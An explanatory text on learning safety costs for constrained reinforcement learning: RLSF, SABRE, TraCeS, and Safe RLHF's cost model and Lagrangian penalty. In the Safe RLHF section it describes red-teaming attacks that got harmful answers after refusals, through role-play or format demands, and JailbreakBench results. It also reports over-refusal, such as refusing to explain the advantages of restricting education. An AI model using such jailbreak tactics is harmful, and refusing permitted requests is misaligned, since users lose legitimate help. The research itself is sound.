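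These results come from tasks with two very different amounts of feedback. In seven of the benchmark tasks, such as running under a speed limit, the evaluator gave one label per run. In the goal, push and driving tasks, the evaluator labelled every step. Contact with a small obstacle lasts only a moment, so it is hard to locate within a long segment, and the untrained driving policy was so bad that every long segment would have been unsafe. So in the hardest tasks, RLSF did not have to infer which steps made a segment unsafe.

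Labelling every step also takes a lot of work. In one goal task, the evaluator received about 7,900 runs of 1,000 steps each, or 7.9 million steps to label. At 0.8 seconds per label, the pace of the human overseers in Pong, that would take 73 days without a break. A person could save time by marking whole stretches of video at once, but it would still take far longer than the few hours that Christiano and colleagues needed for most of their tasks.

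A learned cost function can be reused, so one round of labelling can serve more than one robot. Chirra and colleagues learned cost functions while training Point, a simple robot that can only turn and drive, then used them unchanged to train a four-legged robot called Doggo from scratch. The cost network received only readings about the surroundings, such as the distance to obstacles, and not the robot's own speed or acceleration. In the goal task, Doggo's average cost was 37.3 with the transferred cost function and 40.9 with the true one, against a limit of 40. In the circling task, Doggo broke the boundary rule on 0.18 per cent of steps with the transferred function and 0.63 per cent with the true one. With the transferred functions, it also earned 17 per cent less reward in the goal task and 26 per cent less in the circling task, as expected if they err towards caution. These results give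 some support to the conjecture by Ray and colleagues that learned costs transfer well, although they meant transfer to new tasks, and here only the robot's body changed.

### Avoiding every unsafe action during training

RLSF can only learn from accidents that the robot has had. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) aims to avoid accidents altogether. Its example is a cleaning robot that has to learn its way around a house without ever rolling down the stairs. The paper's algorithm, SABRE, requests safety labels for single actions in particular states, so it doesn't have to work out which step in a sequence was unsafe. It is designed mainly to request as few labels as possible.

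SABRE starts with a set of candidate safety rules and discards any that contradict a label. The robot takes an action only if every remaining candidate classes it as safe. Otherwise it does something already known to be safe, such as standing still. Between runs, it can ask for labels on actions it has never taken, but only in states it has seen.

Suppose every candidate has the form "rolling forward is safe if the stairs are more than *x* centimetres away". If the owner says it is safe at 60 centimetres and unsafe at 20, *x* could be anything from 20 to 60, and asking about 40 halves the range. Asking about 80 would not narrow it, since all the remaining candidates agree that 80 is safe. SABRE therefore gives the robot a temporary reward for reaching states where the candidates disagree, and asks for labels of those states. Once the candidates disagree little about the states the robot can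 safely reach, SABRE trains it on the real task, using only actions it has established to be safe.

This saves a lot of labelling. Let ε be the amount by which the final policy may fall short of the best safe one. The number of runs needed grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, but the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore takes at least 100 times as many runs but only about three times as many labels.

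Bennett and colleagues proved that the robot never takes an unsafe action, even during training, and that it very probably ends up with a nearly optimal safe policy. The first guarantee requires a known safe fallback, a labeller who never errs and a set of candidate rules that includes the correct one. The second also requires a reinforcement learning algorithm that reliably finds good policies. A single wrong label could eliminate the correct rule, and the robot might then treat a dangerous action as proven safe. RLSF's majority count is less affected by isolated mistakes, but it offers no protection during training.

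SABRE's only test was a small simulated problem with four actions and runs of five steps. Over 7,000 runs it took no unsafe actions, reached a nearly optimal reward and asked about roughly 0.2 per cent of the state–action pairs it encountered. The safety rule was a simple linear function of features given to the agent. A robot that has to recognise a staircase from camera images would not be given such features, and it would be hard to know whether the candidate rules included the correct one.

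### When nobody can state the limit

RLSF requires a known cost limit, and sometimes there isn't an obvious one. A self-driving car may have to leave its lane to avoid a pothole, which is fine at low speed on an empty road but dangerous at high speed in the rain. No fixed number of seconds outside the lane covers both cases, but someone who watches the drive can still judge whether it was acceptable. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) try to learn from such judgments alone, without being given the cost or the limit. They assume that once a run becomes unacceptable, nothing the agent does later can make it acceptable.

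TraCeS returns to a product of step probabilities, but each factor is now the number by which a step multiplies the chance that the run is still acceptable. If a drive begins with two ordinary steps, each with a factor of 0.99, followed by a sharp swerve with a factor of 0.3, the chance that it is still acceptable falls to 0.29. The cost of each step is the negative logarithm of its factor, so the three steps have costs of 0.01, 0.01 and 1.20. These costs add up over the run, as PPO-Lagrangian requires. The network also keeps a summary of the run so far, so a second swerve can have a higher cost than the first.

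Low and colleagues use sums of logarithms to avoid problems with long products, and they cap the cost of any step at 7. In the longer tasks, they also ask the evaluator to judge every 20 steps whether the run has been acceptable so far. Because violations are irreversible, the first unacceptable verdict identifies the 20-step stretch in which the run went wrong, which already solves much of the credit assignment problem.

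The designer chooses what share of runs should be acceptable instead of setting a cost limit, and TraCeS converts this share into a limit on its own learned cost. For a share of 90 per cent, the limit is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The conversion is strict enough to reject some policies that meet the chosen share. If nine runs in ten are certain to be acceptable and the tenth has a 30 per cent chance of being acceptable, the average chance is 93 per cent, but the average cost is 0.12, which is above the limit.

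On all 12 simulated tasks with a hidden limit of 25, the average true cost of the trained policies was below the limit. Low and colleagues also ran RLSF on eight of these tasks, and TraCeS earned more reward on six of them. RLSF was often far more cautious than necessary, with an average cost of only 1.6 on one circling task. On another it averaged 33.8, above the limit, so it does not always err on the side of caution in practice. On a walking task, RLSF earned more reward than TraCeS at a lower cost, though it used nearly three times as many labelled runs.

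The interim verdicts seem to matter a lot. When the evaluator gave only one verdict, at the end of each run, the average cost exceeded the limit on two of the four tasks tested, reaching 50.8 on one of them. This happened even with 5,000 labelled runs, which suggests that a single verdict on a long run is weak evidence about its individual steps.

### Right about every run, wrong about the average

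A model can also learn costs from comparisons between runs. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that a cost model based on the Bradley–Terry formula can rank runs correctly and still misjudge their average cost, to which the limit applies. Labelling each run as safe or unsafe as well, as Safe RLHF does for chatbot replies, doesn't solve this.

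Suppose the cost limit is 20. Nine runs out of ten have a cost of 10, and in the tenth the robot gets wedged among obstacles and incurs a cost of 200. The average is 29, so the policy is unsafe. A cost model whose scale puts the limit at zero might score the nine ordinary runs at −1 and the tenth at +3. These scores rank the runs correctly and put each one on the right side of zero, but they average −0.6, so the policy appears safe. Training does little to raise the +3, because the formula already gives that run a 95 per cent chance of being unsafe. The true costs have a long tail of this kind whenever one accident leads to more.

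Li and colleagues compared three ways of learning the cost on navigation tasks: a cost model adapted from Safe RLHF, RLSF, and their own method. The table gives the average true cost of the trained policies.

| Task | Cost limit | Adapted from Safe RLHF | RLSF | Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 20 | 26.97 | 8.20 | 18.50 |
| Push a box | 35 | 41.85 | 20.05 | 34.86 |
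| Press the right button | 40 | 50.78 | 4.26 | 37.51 |

Policies trained with the model adapted from Safe RLHF broke the real cost limit on all three tasks, even though the model scored them close to its own limit of zero (0.12, 1.62 and −0.51). RLSF instead overestimated the cost, which greatly reduced its reward. On the goal task it earned 5.78 points, compared with 23.50 for PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost. Chirra and colleagues had reported 24.65 for RLSF on a similar task, but with a label for every step and a limit of 40. Segment length probably explains much of the gap, because longer segments greatly increased the overestimate in their own tests on that task.

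Li and colleagues propose a margin, which they call a dead zone, to correct this. During training, an unsafe run counts as correctly classified only if its score exceeds zero by the margin. This raises the scores of unsafe runs, and therefore the average. The margin starts at 1 and is adjusted until the model classifies the same share of runs as unsafe as the evaluator does. They proved that a margin raises the scores of unsafe runs, but not that it raises them by the right amount. In their tests, a margin of 0.1 was too small and a margin of 2 made the policy too cautious, so the method corrects the average only if the margin is well tuned.

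A cost model's accuracy on individual runs was a poor guide to whether the policy would stay within the limit. On the button task, the model adapted from Safe RLHF classified 82 per cent of runs correctly and the improved model 80 per cent, but only the improved model kept the policy within the limit. A developer who compared the two models only on held-out labels would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

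### Preferences that mix the task with safety

All these methods use labels that are explicitly about safety, but many existing datasets record only which of two runs someone preferred. The people choosing may have wanted different things, such as a fast robot or a slow one, while all of them disliked collisions. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, ask whether they can recover this shared concern for safety and apply it to a new task.

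They first proved that if everyone's penalty for an unsafe step is large enough, a single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons will rank every safe run above every unsafe one. The penalty must be more than twice the most that the other rewards could add up to over a run. For example, if a run has 100 steps and each is worth between −1 and 1 point to a user, two runs can differ by at most 200 points, so a penalty above 200 always outweighs that difference. This is a strong condition, because it excludes anyone who would accept a scuffed bumper in return for a faster delivery.

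Their second, less encouraging result is that if one group of users supplies a large enough share of the data, the reward model's ranking matches that group's exactly, even on matters unrelated to safety. The share required ranges from half the data to nearly all of it, depending on how the group ranks the runs on which users disagree. Lin and Brown trained a reward model on data in which the majority contributed ten times as many preferences as the others. The model still scored safe runs above unsafe ones, but it also favoured the majority's preferred running speed. Anyone who added this reward to a new task would also add that speed preference, and would have to choose how to weight the two rewards.

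They therefore combine behaviours instead of rewards. Their method learns a range of skills from the crowd's preferences, then trains a higher-level policy to choose among them using only the new task's reward. The skills already reflect the crowd's shared aversion to danger, so nobody has to set a cost, limit or weight. They report much lower safety costs than from training on the task reward alone, and task performance similar to that of policies trained with the true safety signal. But the robot can only use behaviours that resemble what somebody in the crowd preferred, and two skills that are safe separately may be dangerous in sequence, such as speeding up and then turning sharply. Asking people about safety directly, where possible, seems simpler than extracting it from their preferences afterwards.

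Other research infers the constraint without labels, from experts who behave safely. For example, *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) takes it as a sign that something is forbidden when the expert could have earned more reward by behaving slightly differently.

### Simulated evaluators and real ones

In RLSF's experiments, the evaluator was a script with access to the true cost. Li and colleagues also generated their labels for robots and driving from the true cost, and SABRE's test used an error-free oracle. Li and colleagues used human labels in a preliminary test on a small language model, which they trained on the Safe RLHF data. An AI judge gave their model a win rate of 82.1 per cent for harmlessness, compared with 76.5 per cent for one trained by the standard Safe RLHF method. That test had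 no credit-assignment problem, so it provides little evidence about assigning costs to steps.

Low and colleagues used simulated labels for their 12 main tasks but also ran a small study with one human annotator, who watched a simulated cheetah and marked a run as a violation if it fell over within 150 steps. They switched off the task reward, so the policy learned only from these labels, and repeated the experiment three times with 100 labelled runs each. TraCeS kept the cheetah upright in 66.7 per cent of test runs, compared with 50.0 per cent for RLSF and 33.3 per cent for a simpler method. The results varied so much between repetitions that this ranking could easily be due to chance. Falls are also easy to see, and without a task reward the policy did not have to trade usefulness against safety.

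Their test with deliberately corrupted labels may be more informative. With 1,000 labelled runs and one label in five flipped at random, the average cost exceeded the limit of 25 on three of four tasks. It was highest for a hopping robot, at 49.0, and flipping just 5 per cent of the labels raised that robot's average to 33.9. The BeaverTails labellers disagreed about the safety of chatbot answers nearly one time in five, which suggests that error rates in this range are realistic, though text may be a poor guide to robots. Real mistakes also tend to cluster around particular kinds of harm, as with the camera's blind spot, and random flips don't test for that.

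Researchers have a good reason to use scripts instead of human labellers. They need a true cost to measure how safe a trained policy is, and when a task has one, a script can use it to produce the labels. There is no true cost for frightening a pedestrian, so a study of it would need people to label the training runs and other people to judge the finished policy. The Atari and three-dimensional arena experiments used human labels on a larger scale, but neither trained a policy to keep a learned cost under a limit.

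## How Safe RLHF trains a reward model and a cost model

Dai and colleagues released Safe RLHF in 2023 and published it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. They describe it as the first method to combine constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF. For chatbot responses, setting the zero point of the cost scale is harder than credit assignment, because the cost limit is meaningful only if zero separates acceptable from unacceptable responses for every prompt.

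In each round of training, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, and labellers mark and rank them under the two-stage BeaverTails scheme. The reward model and the cost model learn from these labels. PPO then trains the policy to earn a high average reward while keeping its average cost under the limit, using a penalty weight that adjusts automatically. Both models start as copies of LLaMA-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, and the policy is the same size.

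### A loss for each model

Training a network means adjusting it to reduce a number called the loss. The reward model's loss comes straight from the Bradley–Terry formula:

reward loss = −ln σ(R(better) − R(worse))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the labeller's choice. It is 0.127 when that probability is 88 per cent and 2.127 when it is 12 per cent.

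For the reward model, "better" means more helpful, even if the response is harmful. When someone asks how to become a serial killer, detailed advice should get a higher reward than a refusal, and its harmfulness should affect only the cost. The models seem to separate helpfulness from harmfulness fairly well. In the BeaverTails project, Ji and colleagues found no significant correlation between the reward model's scores and the safety labels.

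The cost model's loss has a ranking term and two safe/unsafe terms:

cost loss = −ln σ(C(H) − C(L)) − ln σ(s(H) × C(H)) − ln σ(s(L) × C(L))

H is the response the labeller ranked as more harmful, and L is the less harmful one. The sign s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The ranking term falls as H's cost rises above L's. The other two terms fall as the cost of an unsafe response rises above zero or the cost of a safe one drops below zero.

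Suppose H is unsafe and L is safe, and the cost model gives them costs of 1.2 and −0.8. The table shows the loss for these costs and for the same costs with 5 added to each.

| Term | Costs 1.2 and −0.8 | Costs 6.2 and 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| H ranked above L | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| H unsafe | 0.263 | 0.002 |
| L safe | 0.371 | 4.215 |
| Total | 0.761 | 4.344 |

The shift doesn't change the ranking term, but it raises the safe response's cost well above zero, which makes the term for its safety label more than ten times larger.

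Dai and colleagues interpret the safe/unsafe terms as comparisons too. They compare each response with a hypothetical one that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a person would pick a response with cost C as more harmful than the border response is σ(C − 0), or σ(C). For a cost of 1.2, this is 77 per cent. An "unsafe" label means that a person considers the response more harmful than the border one, and a "safe" label means that they consider it less harmful. Nobody has to write the border response, since the formula uses only its cost.

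Labellers only compare responses to the same prompt, so their rankings can't show whether the worst response about shoplifting is more harmful than the best one about explosives. The safe/unsafe labels also put responses to different prompts on one scale, at least near zero, because the border response has a cost of zero for every prompt. A common scale matters because the limit applies to the policy's average cost over all prompts.

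The labels provide much less information about the scale of costs further from zero. A person who labels two responses unsafe and ranks one as more harmful hasn't said whether it is twice as harmful or a hundred times. The loss keeps falling as correct scores become more extreme, so from the second round the researchers added a small penalty equal to 0.01 times the score squared. In the first round, without this penalty, costs on the test data ranged from roughly −20 to 20.

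### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started with their own reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions and answers. The model is small and dated by 2026 standards. They chose it partly because it produced both harmless and harmful responses, often to the same prompt, so labellers could compare them. They called the policies from the three rounds Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

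In each round, the policy generated three to six different responses per prompt, and the researchers formed every possible pair. Before the second and third rounds, they red-teamed the latest policy, meaning they tried to provoke it into harmful responses. They added prompts that exposed weaknesses, 464 in the second round and 636 in the third. After the first round, they tightened the limit on average cost from 0 to −3.

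Some attacks drew harmful content from the policy even after it refused. When the researchers asked Beaver-v1 for the ideal murder weapon, it declined to answer but then discussed which weapons would suit which situations. Other attacks used role-play, asked for the advantages of something harmful, or demanded a particular format. For example, Beaver-v1 wrote a Python program that used race to decide whether someone was a good government official. Beaver-v3 refused all of these requests. It also refused to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, although Beaver-v2 had explained them. The researchers count this as an improvement, but a student preparing for a debate might reasonably call it over-refusal.

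The table shows how the labelled data changed over the three rounds and how accurate the models were on test data. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model's ranking matched the labeller's.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response pairs | 31,335 | 30,523 | 33,300 |
| Both responses safe | 41% | 62% | 83% |
| Both responses unsafe | 44% | 21% | 6% |
| Reward model, ranking | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% |
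| Cost model, ranking | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |
| Cost model, safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |

Ranking accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on safe/unsafe labels fell by about ten percentage points after the first round. Obviously harmful responses had probably become rare by then, and the red-team prompts were designed to produce less obvious ones. Most responses were now safe, which makes the later figures less impressive. If the test data had the same mix as the table, a model that labelled every response safe would have been right about 70 per cent of the time in the second round and 89 per cent in the third, slightly better than the third cost model's 85.88 per cent. The cost model's accuracy on harmful responses alone would be more informative.

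The policies nevertheless improved a great deal. Labellers judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of Beaver-v3's. When people compared the models' responses in pairs, Beaver-v3 scored 363.86 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 237.98 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means people would prefer Beaver-v3's response about 89 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 80 per cent for harmlessness. When GPT-4 judged the responses, the gains were 244.91 points for helpfulness and 268.31 for harmlessness.

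These gains came from the whole procedure, including the new prompts and three rounds of fresh labels, so they don't show how much the separate cost model contributed. Alpaca-7B was also easy to improve, since more than half of its responses were harmful. The evaluation prompts came partly from the same red-teaming sessions and public datasets as the training prompts, although the researchers kept the two sets separate.

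The policy seems to do much worse on less familiar attacks. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) tested a Safe RLHF policy on the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, which are designed to get past a model's safety training. Human evaluators judged 43 per cent of its responses unsafe.

### Replacing the cost model with a classifier

Dai and colleagues tested a simpler design that drops the harm rankings. They trained an ordinary classifier on the safe/unsafe labels and used its raw score as the cost. According to GPT-4's judgements, the resulting policy improved much less in harmlessness than the one trained with the full cost model.

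Safe RLHF attributes the difference to the rankings, which give the policy a direction to improve in. Suppose a policy has three unsafe ways to answer a question about robbing a bank: a joke that makes robbery sound fun, a list of general tips, and a detailed plan. A classifier's score mostly reflects its confidence that a response is unsafe, which may be equally high for all three, so the policy gains little by moving from the plan to the joke. A cost model trained on rankings would give the joke a lower cost than the plan. This should matter most early in training, when many prompts produce only unsafe responses.

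Without the safe/unsafe terms, the algorithm cannot determine whether the policy is within its limit, so it has no basis for adjusting the penalty weight. Dai and colleagues point out that the method then amounts to training on a reward with a fixed penalty weight.

### Do rankings make safe responses look unsafe?

Pandit and colleagues argue that the rankings do more harm than good. When labellers compare two safe responses, they must still rank one as more harmful, and the ranking term raises its cost. In their example, a very safe response, A, has a cost fixed at −0.9, and labellers always rank another safe response, B, as slightly more harmful. The ranking term pushes B's cost up, while the term for its safe label pushes it down. Five responses form ten pairs, so the example uses ten ranking terms and five label terms. These balance at a cost of about 0.1, so the cost model would classify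 B as unsafe. More responses would make the problem worse, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of responses.

But this miscounts the terms. With five responses, B appears in only four of the ten pairs, and Safe RLHF's loss includes a label term for both responses in every pair. B therefore has four ranking terms and four label terms. If all four rankings push it up as strongly as the comparison with A does, the forces balance where

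σ(−0.9 − C(B)) = σ(C(B))

The solution is C(B) = −0.45, halfway between A and the border, so B still counts as safe.

The same reasoning works for any number of responses. Suppose the highest cost among the safe responses is above zero, and consider the response with that cost. In a pair with another safe response, the ranking term can push its cost up with a force of at most one half, because the other response's cost is no higher. Its safety label pushes the cost down with a force of more than one half. In a pair with an unsafe response, both terms push the cost down. Lowering the cost therefore reduces the loss, so at the minimum no safe response has a cost above zero. This assumes that labellers always rank safe responses as more harmless than unsafe ones, and that the network can give each response any score.

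Pandit and colleagues also present a numerical example in which the loss is 12.2 even though the model has scored both responses correctly. The loss is high because they put the safe response where Safe RLHF's formula expects the more harmful one. With the two responses in the right places, the loss is about 0.44.

A weaker version of their objection still holds. A real network can't give every response its ideal score, and rankings keep some safe responses closer to zero than the labels alone would. A small error could misclassify a safe response scored −0.45 as unsafe, but not one scored −5. By the third round, 83 per cent of the ranked pairs consisted of two safe responses. The policy can also lower its average cost by replacing a safe response with an even safer one. If labellers rank bland responses as the most harmless, training pushes the policy towards blandness whenever the penalty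 is active.

### Alarming words in safe responses

The other part of the criticism is that the cost model responds to alarming words rather than the meaning of the text. Pandit and colleagues list harmless responses with positive costs, including an explanation of how forensic scientists detect poison (0.60) and advice to call a locksmith instead of picking a lock (0.80). A firm refusal to help someone steal government data got 0.70, perhaps because it described the practice as dangerous and unethical.

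These scores are close to the border on a scale that ran from about −20 to 20. The cost model hardly distinguished these harmless responses from one that Pandit and colleagues did consider unsafe, which suggested ways for citizens in a dystopian novel to smuggle information past surveillance. The model gave that response 0.84. It is debatable whether the response is really unsafe, though. It recommends coded messages and virtual private networks, and the researchers label anything that could help a malicious user as unsafe, whatever the person's purpose.

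Their replacement cost model is a classifier with no ranking term. They started from LLaMA-2-7B-chat, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, and retrained its last six layers on 2,500 labelled prompt-response pairs. The pairs include many safe responses with sensitive vocabulary, so that the classifier can't rely on single words. It outputs a probability between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe).

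For a closer comparison, the classifier was also trained on Safe RLHF's training data, and both models were tested on 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's test set.

| Cost model | Safe responses classed as safe | Unsafe responses classed as unsafe | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 44 of 466 | 534 of 534 | 57.8% |
| Pandit and colleagues | 444 of 466 | 526 of 534 | 97.0% |

Safe RLHF's cost model does very badly here, which is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of at least 84 per cent that Dai and colleagues reported in every round. If all of a model's scores were too high, it would catch every unsafe response and reject most safe ones, as in the table, even if it ranked them well. A different cut-off or input format could cause such a shift. A failure to generalise could too, but the original tests would probably have shown some sign of it.

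Pandit and colleagues also tested the Safe RLHF policy on XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming and 200 harmful ones. Human evaluators found that the policy correctly answered 221 of the harmless prompts and correctly refused 179 of the harmful ones. The cost model's scores put those counts at only 18 and 14, about 7 per cent of each set of prompts. The cost model rejected nearly every response, including proper refusals, so it was a poor measure of safety in that experiment. But these results don't show that alarming words were the cause. Scoring the same response with and without the suspect word would test that better.

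The replacement improved the policies. Pandit and colleagues trained four policies, pairing each cost model with Safe RLHF's self-adjusting penalty and with their own penalty, which has a fixed weight and applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. Human evaluators then judged the policies' responses to the JailbreakBench prompts.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
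| Safe RLHF | Self-adjusting | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed weight | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Replacement | Self-adjusting | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Replacement | Fixed weight | 91.5% | 85.5% |

With the self-adjusting penalty, the new cost model alone raised the share of safe responses by 14 percentage points. WildGuard, a safety classifier from another research group, gave similar results. So Safe RLHF's cost model could be much better.

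It is less clear that the rankings were to blame. The replacement also had a newer starting model with its own safety training, and training data that focused on the kind of attack in the test. Any of these could explain the gain. In Dai and colleagues' own experiment, a plain classifier did worse, which suggests that the rankings help. The two results may be compatible if rankings help mainly when most responses are unsafe and the policy still needs to change a lot. Settling this would require training two cost models from the same starting network on the same labels, one with the ranking term and one without, and then training a policy with each.

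### Safe RLHF for images and text

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that take an image along with a written prompt. The image can make a harmless question dangerous. The researchers found images on the web for 20 categories of harm, used a language model to write prompts about them, and collected pairs of responses from several models. The resulting dataset, BeaverTails-V, has separate preferences for helpfulness and safety, like its text-only predecessor.

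A safe/unsafe label worked poorly for images because annotators focused on different parts of the same picture and reached different verdicts. The researchers therefore graded safety on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. Refusals without guidance get 0 or 1, while responses that warn the user and explain the risks get 2 or 3. Rankings based on this scale should give a policy some incentive to do more than refuse.

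The cost loss has the same three terms as before, but multiplies the safe/unsafe terms by an adjustable weight, *k*. When *k* is 1, it is the Safe RLHF loss. A larger *k* pushes the costs of safe responses further below zero, which would partly address Pandit and colleagues' concern about rankings while still using rankings.

Ji and colleagues also measured how much data each model needs.

| Preference pairs | Reward model, ranking | Cost model, ranking | Cost model, safe or unsafe |
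|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 82.2% | 54.5% | 66.1% |
| 10,000 | 83.6% | 76.6% | 87.8% |
| 30,000 | 86.3% | 80.4% | 89.7% |

With 5,000 pairs, the reward model was already close to its best, while the cost model ranked harm little better than chance, so a team with few labels could end up with a useful reward model and an almost useless cost model. Most of the cost model's improvement came with the next 5,000 pairs, so the extra data needed is modest, at least for this dataset.

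Ji and colleagues trained three models with about seven billion parameters each and had GPT-4o compare their responses with those of the original models on five benchmarks. On every benchmark, each trained model won most of the safety comparisons and most of the helpfulness comparisons. The researchers summarise the gains as 34.2 per cent for safety and 34.3 per cent for helpfulness. These figures seem to be relative to the 50 per cent that two equally good models would each win. One of the three, LLaVA-1.6-7B, won an average of 66.7 per cent of comparisons for safety and 67.1 per cent for helpfulness, about a third more than 50 per cent.

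Training on safety alone produced safer responses than Safe RLHF-V in some cases. On the BeaverTails-V test set, an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, won 95.7 per cent of safety comparisons after PPO training with only safety preferences, and 57.9 per cent after Safe RLHF-V. A lower safety score is expected because Safe RLHF-V stops penalising cost once the average is within the limit, and the model also won 77.0 per cent of helpfulness comparisons after this training. But 57.9 per cent is a small improvement in safety, and a developer who needed more would have to set a stricter limit.

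## Training with a penalty that adjusts itself

Safe RLHF enforces its cost limit in the same way as PPO-Lagrangian, with an adjustable penalty on the cost. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the weight of this penalty, the Lagrange multiplier λ, as a learned price of breaking the limit. Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model and the cost model score each response.
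3. PPO adjusts the policy to raise R − λC.
4. The algorithm raises λ if the mean cost is above the limit and lowers it if the mean cost is below.

The simplest rule for the fourth step is

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (mean cost − limit))

The maximum stops λ from becoming negative, which would reward harm.

This procedure is an approximate way of solving a problem with two variables, the policy π and the multiplier λ:

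max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of [J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)]

As before, J_R and J_C are the expected reward and cost, and d is the cost limit. The expression in square brackets is the Lagrangian. If a policy exceeds the limit by 2 points, raising λ from 1 to 100 lowers the Lagrangian from J_R − 2 to J_R − 200. λ can keep rising indefinitely, so this policy can't be the solution. For a policy within the limit, the Lagrangian is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals J_R. The solution is therefore the policy within the limit that has the highest expected reward. Finding the λ that minimises the Lagrangian for every possible policy is impractical, so training adjusts both in small steps, changing the policy to raise the Lagrangian and λ to lower it.

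### How the penalty overshoots

Suppose λ starts at 1, the step size is 0.5 and the limit is zero. If the mean costs in the first three rounds are 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4, λ becomes 1.3, then 1.4, then 1.2. λ rises in the second round even though the cost has fallen by two thirds, because the rule depends only on how far the cost is above or below the limit, not on whether the cost is rising or falling.

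Suppose that the pressure for reward and the penalty balance at λ = 1.1, and that each 0.1 by which λ exceeds this value lowers the next round's mean cost by 0.2, while each 0.1 below it raises the cost by the same amount. These assumptions reproduce the three costs above and give the following sequence.

| Round | Mean cost | λ before | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
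| 3 | −0.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | −0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 5 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Round 7 is identical to round 1, so the cycle never ends. The penalty is strongest just before the cost drops below the limit, and it pushes the cost well below zero. λ then falls while the cost is below the limit, and by round 6 it is too low to stop the cost from rising above the limit again.

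Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, in which the policy and λ together behave like a weight on a spring. In real training, the curvature of the reward and cost functions acts as friction, and enough of it makes the oscillations die out. But in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried, the cost either oscillated or overshot and took a long time to settle. In one task, where the four-legged robot Doggo had to press buttons, the cost oscillated throughout training.

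If λ overshoots in either direction, it can do lasting damage. The policy learns to earn reward in harmful ways while λ is too low, and a chatbot may learn to refuse almost everything if λ is too high. The chatbot then writes few helpful responses for the reward model to score highly, so it could be slow to recover even after λ has fallen.

### Safe RLHF's update

Dai and colleagues first wrote their constraint as a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average instead and added a margin:

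average cost + d ≤ 0

Their d has the opposite sign to the cost limit d in the Lagrangian above. A margin of 3, which they used in the second and third rounds, means the average cost may be at most −3. A larger margin should leave fewer individual responses with a cost above zero.

They update the logarithm of λ:

ln(new λ) = ln λ + α × λ × (average cost + d)

Here α is the step size. Using the logarithm keeps λ above zero without a cut-off. In the first round, λ started at 1, α was 0.01 and the margin was zero, so an average cost of 5 would have raised λ to about 1.05 in one update. Dai and colleagues quadrupled α for the later rounds. They estimate the average cost with a moving average over recent batches, which smooths out noise but adds a delay, because part of the estimate comes from older versions of the policy.

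Because the formula makes the change in ln λ proportional to λ, a small λ grows very slowly. With α at 0.04 and an average cost that stays 2 points above the limit, λ takes more than 110 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1, but only about 13 more to pass 10. If a policy became unsafe again after a long safe period, the penalty would at first do little to correct it, and might later grow too fast.

For the policy's update, Dai and colleagues divide the combined score by 1 + λ:

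(R − λC) / (1 + λ)

The weights on reward and cost then always add up to one. At λ = 1 each counts for half, and at λ = 9 the reward counts for 10 per cent and the cost for 90. Without the division, a large λ would cause very large changes to the policy, which can destabilise training. Stooke and colleagues noted this when they used the same rescaling. Dai and colleagues also apply half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost, so that its weight stays the same whatever the value of λ.

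Their plot of λ and the moving average of the cost during the first round shows λ falling once the policy is within the limit. They interpret this as training that preserves harmlessness without pushing it too far, and they describe the third round similarly. But a fall in λ is weak evidence of this, because the formula lowers λ whenever the average cost is below the limit. It matters more whether the cost then stays below the limit as the penalty weakens, and a single round can't show how reliably it does.

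### Earlier versions in robot control

Safe RLHF took this method from control tasks. In Reward Constrained Policy Optimization, a 2018 algorithm by Tessler and colleagues, a robot trains on the reward minus λ times the cost at every step. The network that predicts future scores changes fastest, the policy changes more slowly, and λ changes slowest.

Tessler and colleagues proved that training converges to a policy within the limit, under two main conditions. First, λ's step size must shrink to a negligible fraction of the policy's. Second, any policy whose cost can't be reduced by small changes must be within the limit. The second condition is plausible for a limit on motor torque, because a robot that does nothing uses no torque. It may also hold for a chatbot that can always refuse. Where it fails, training can get stuck at a policy that breaks the limit, however high λ rises.

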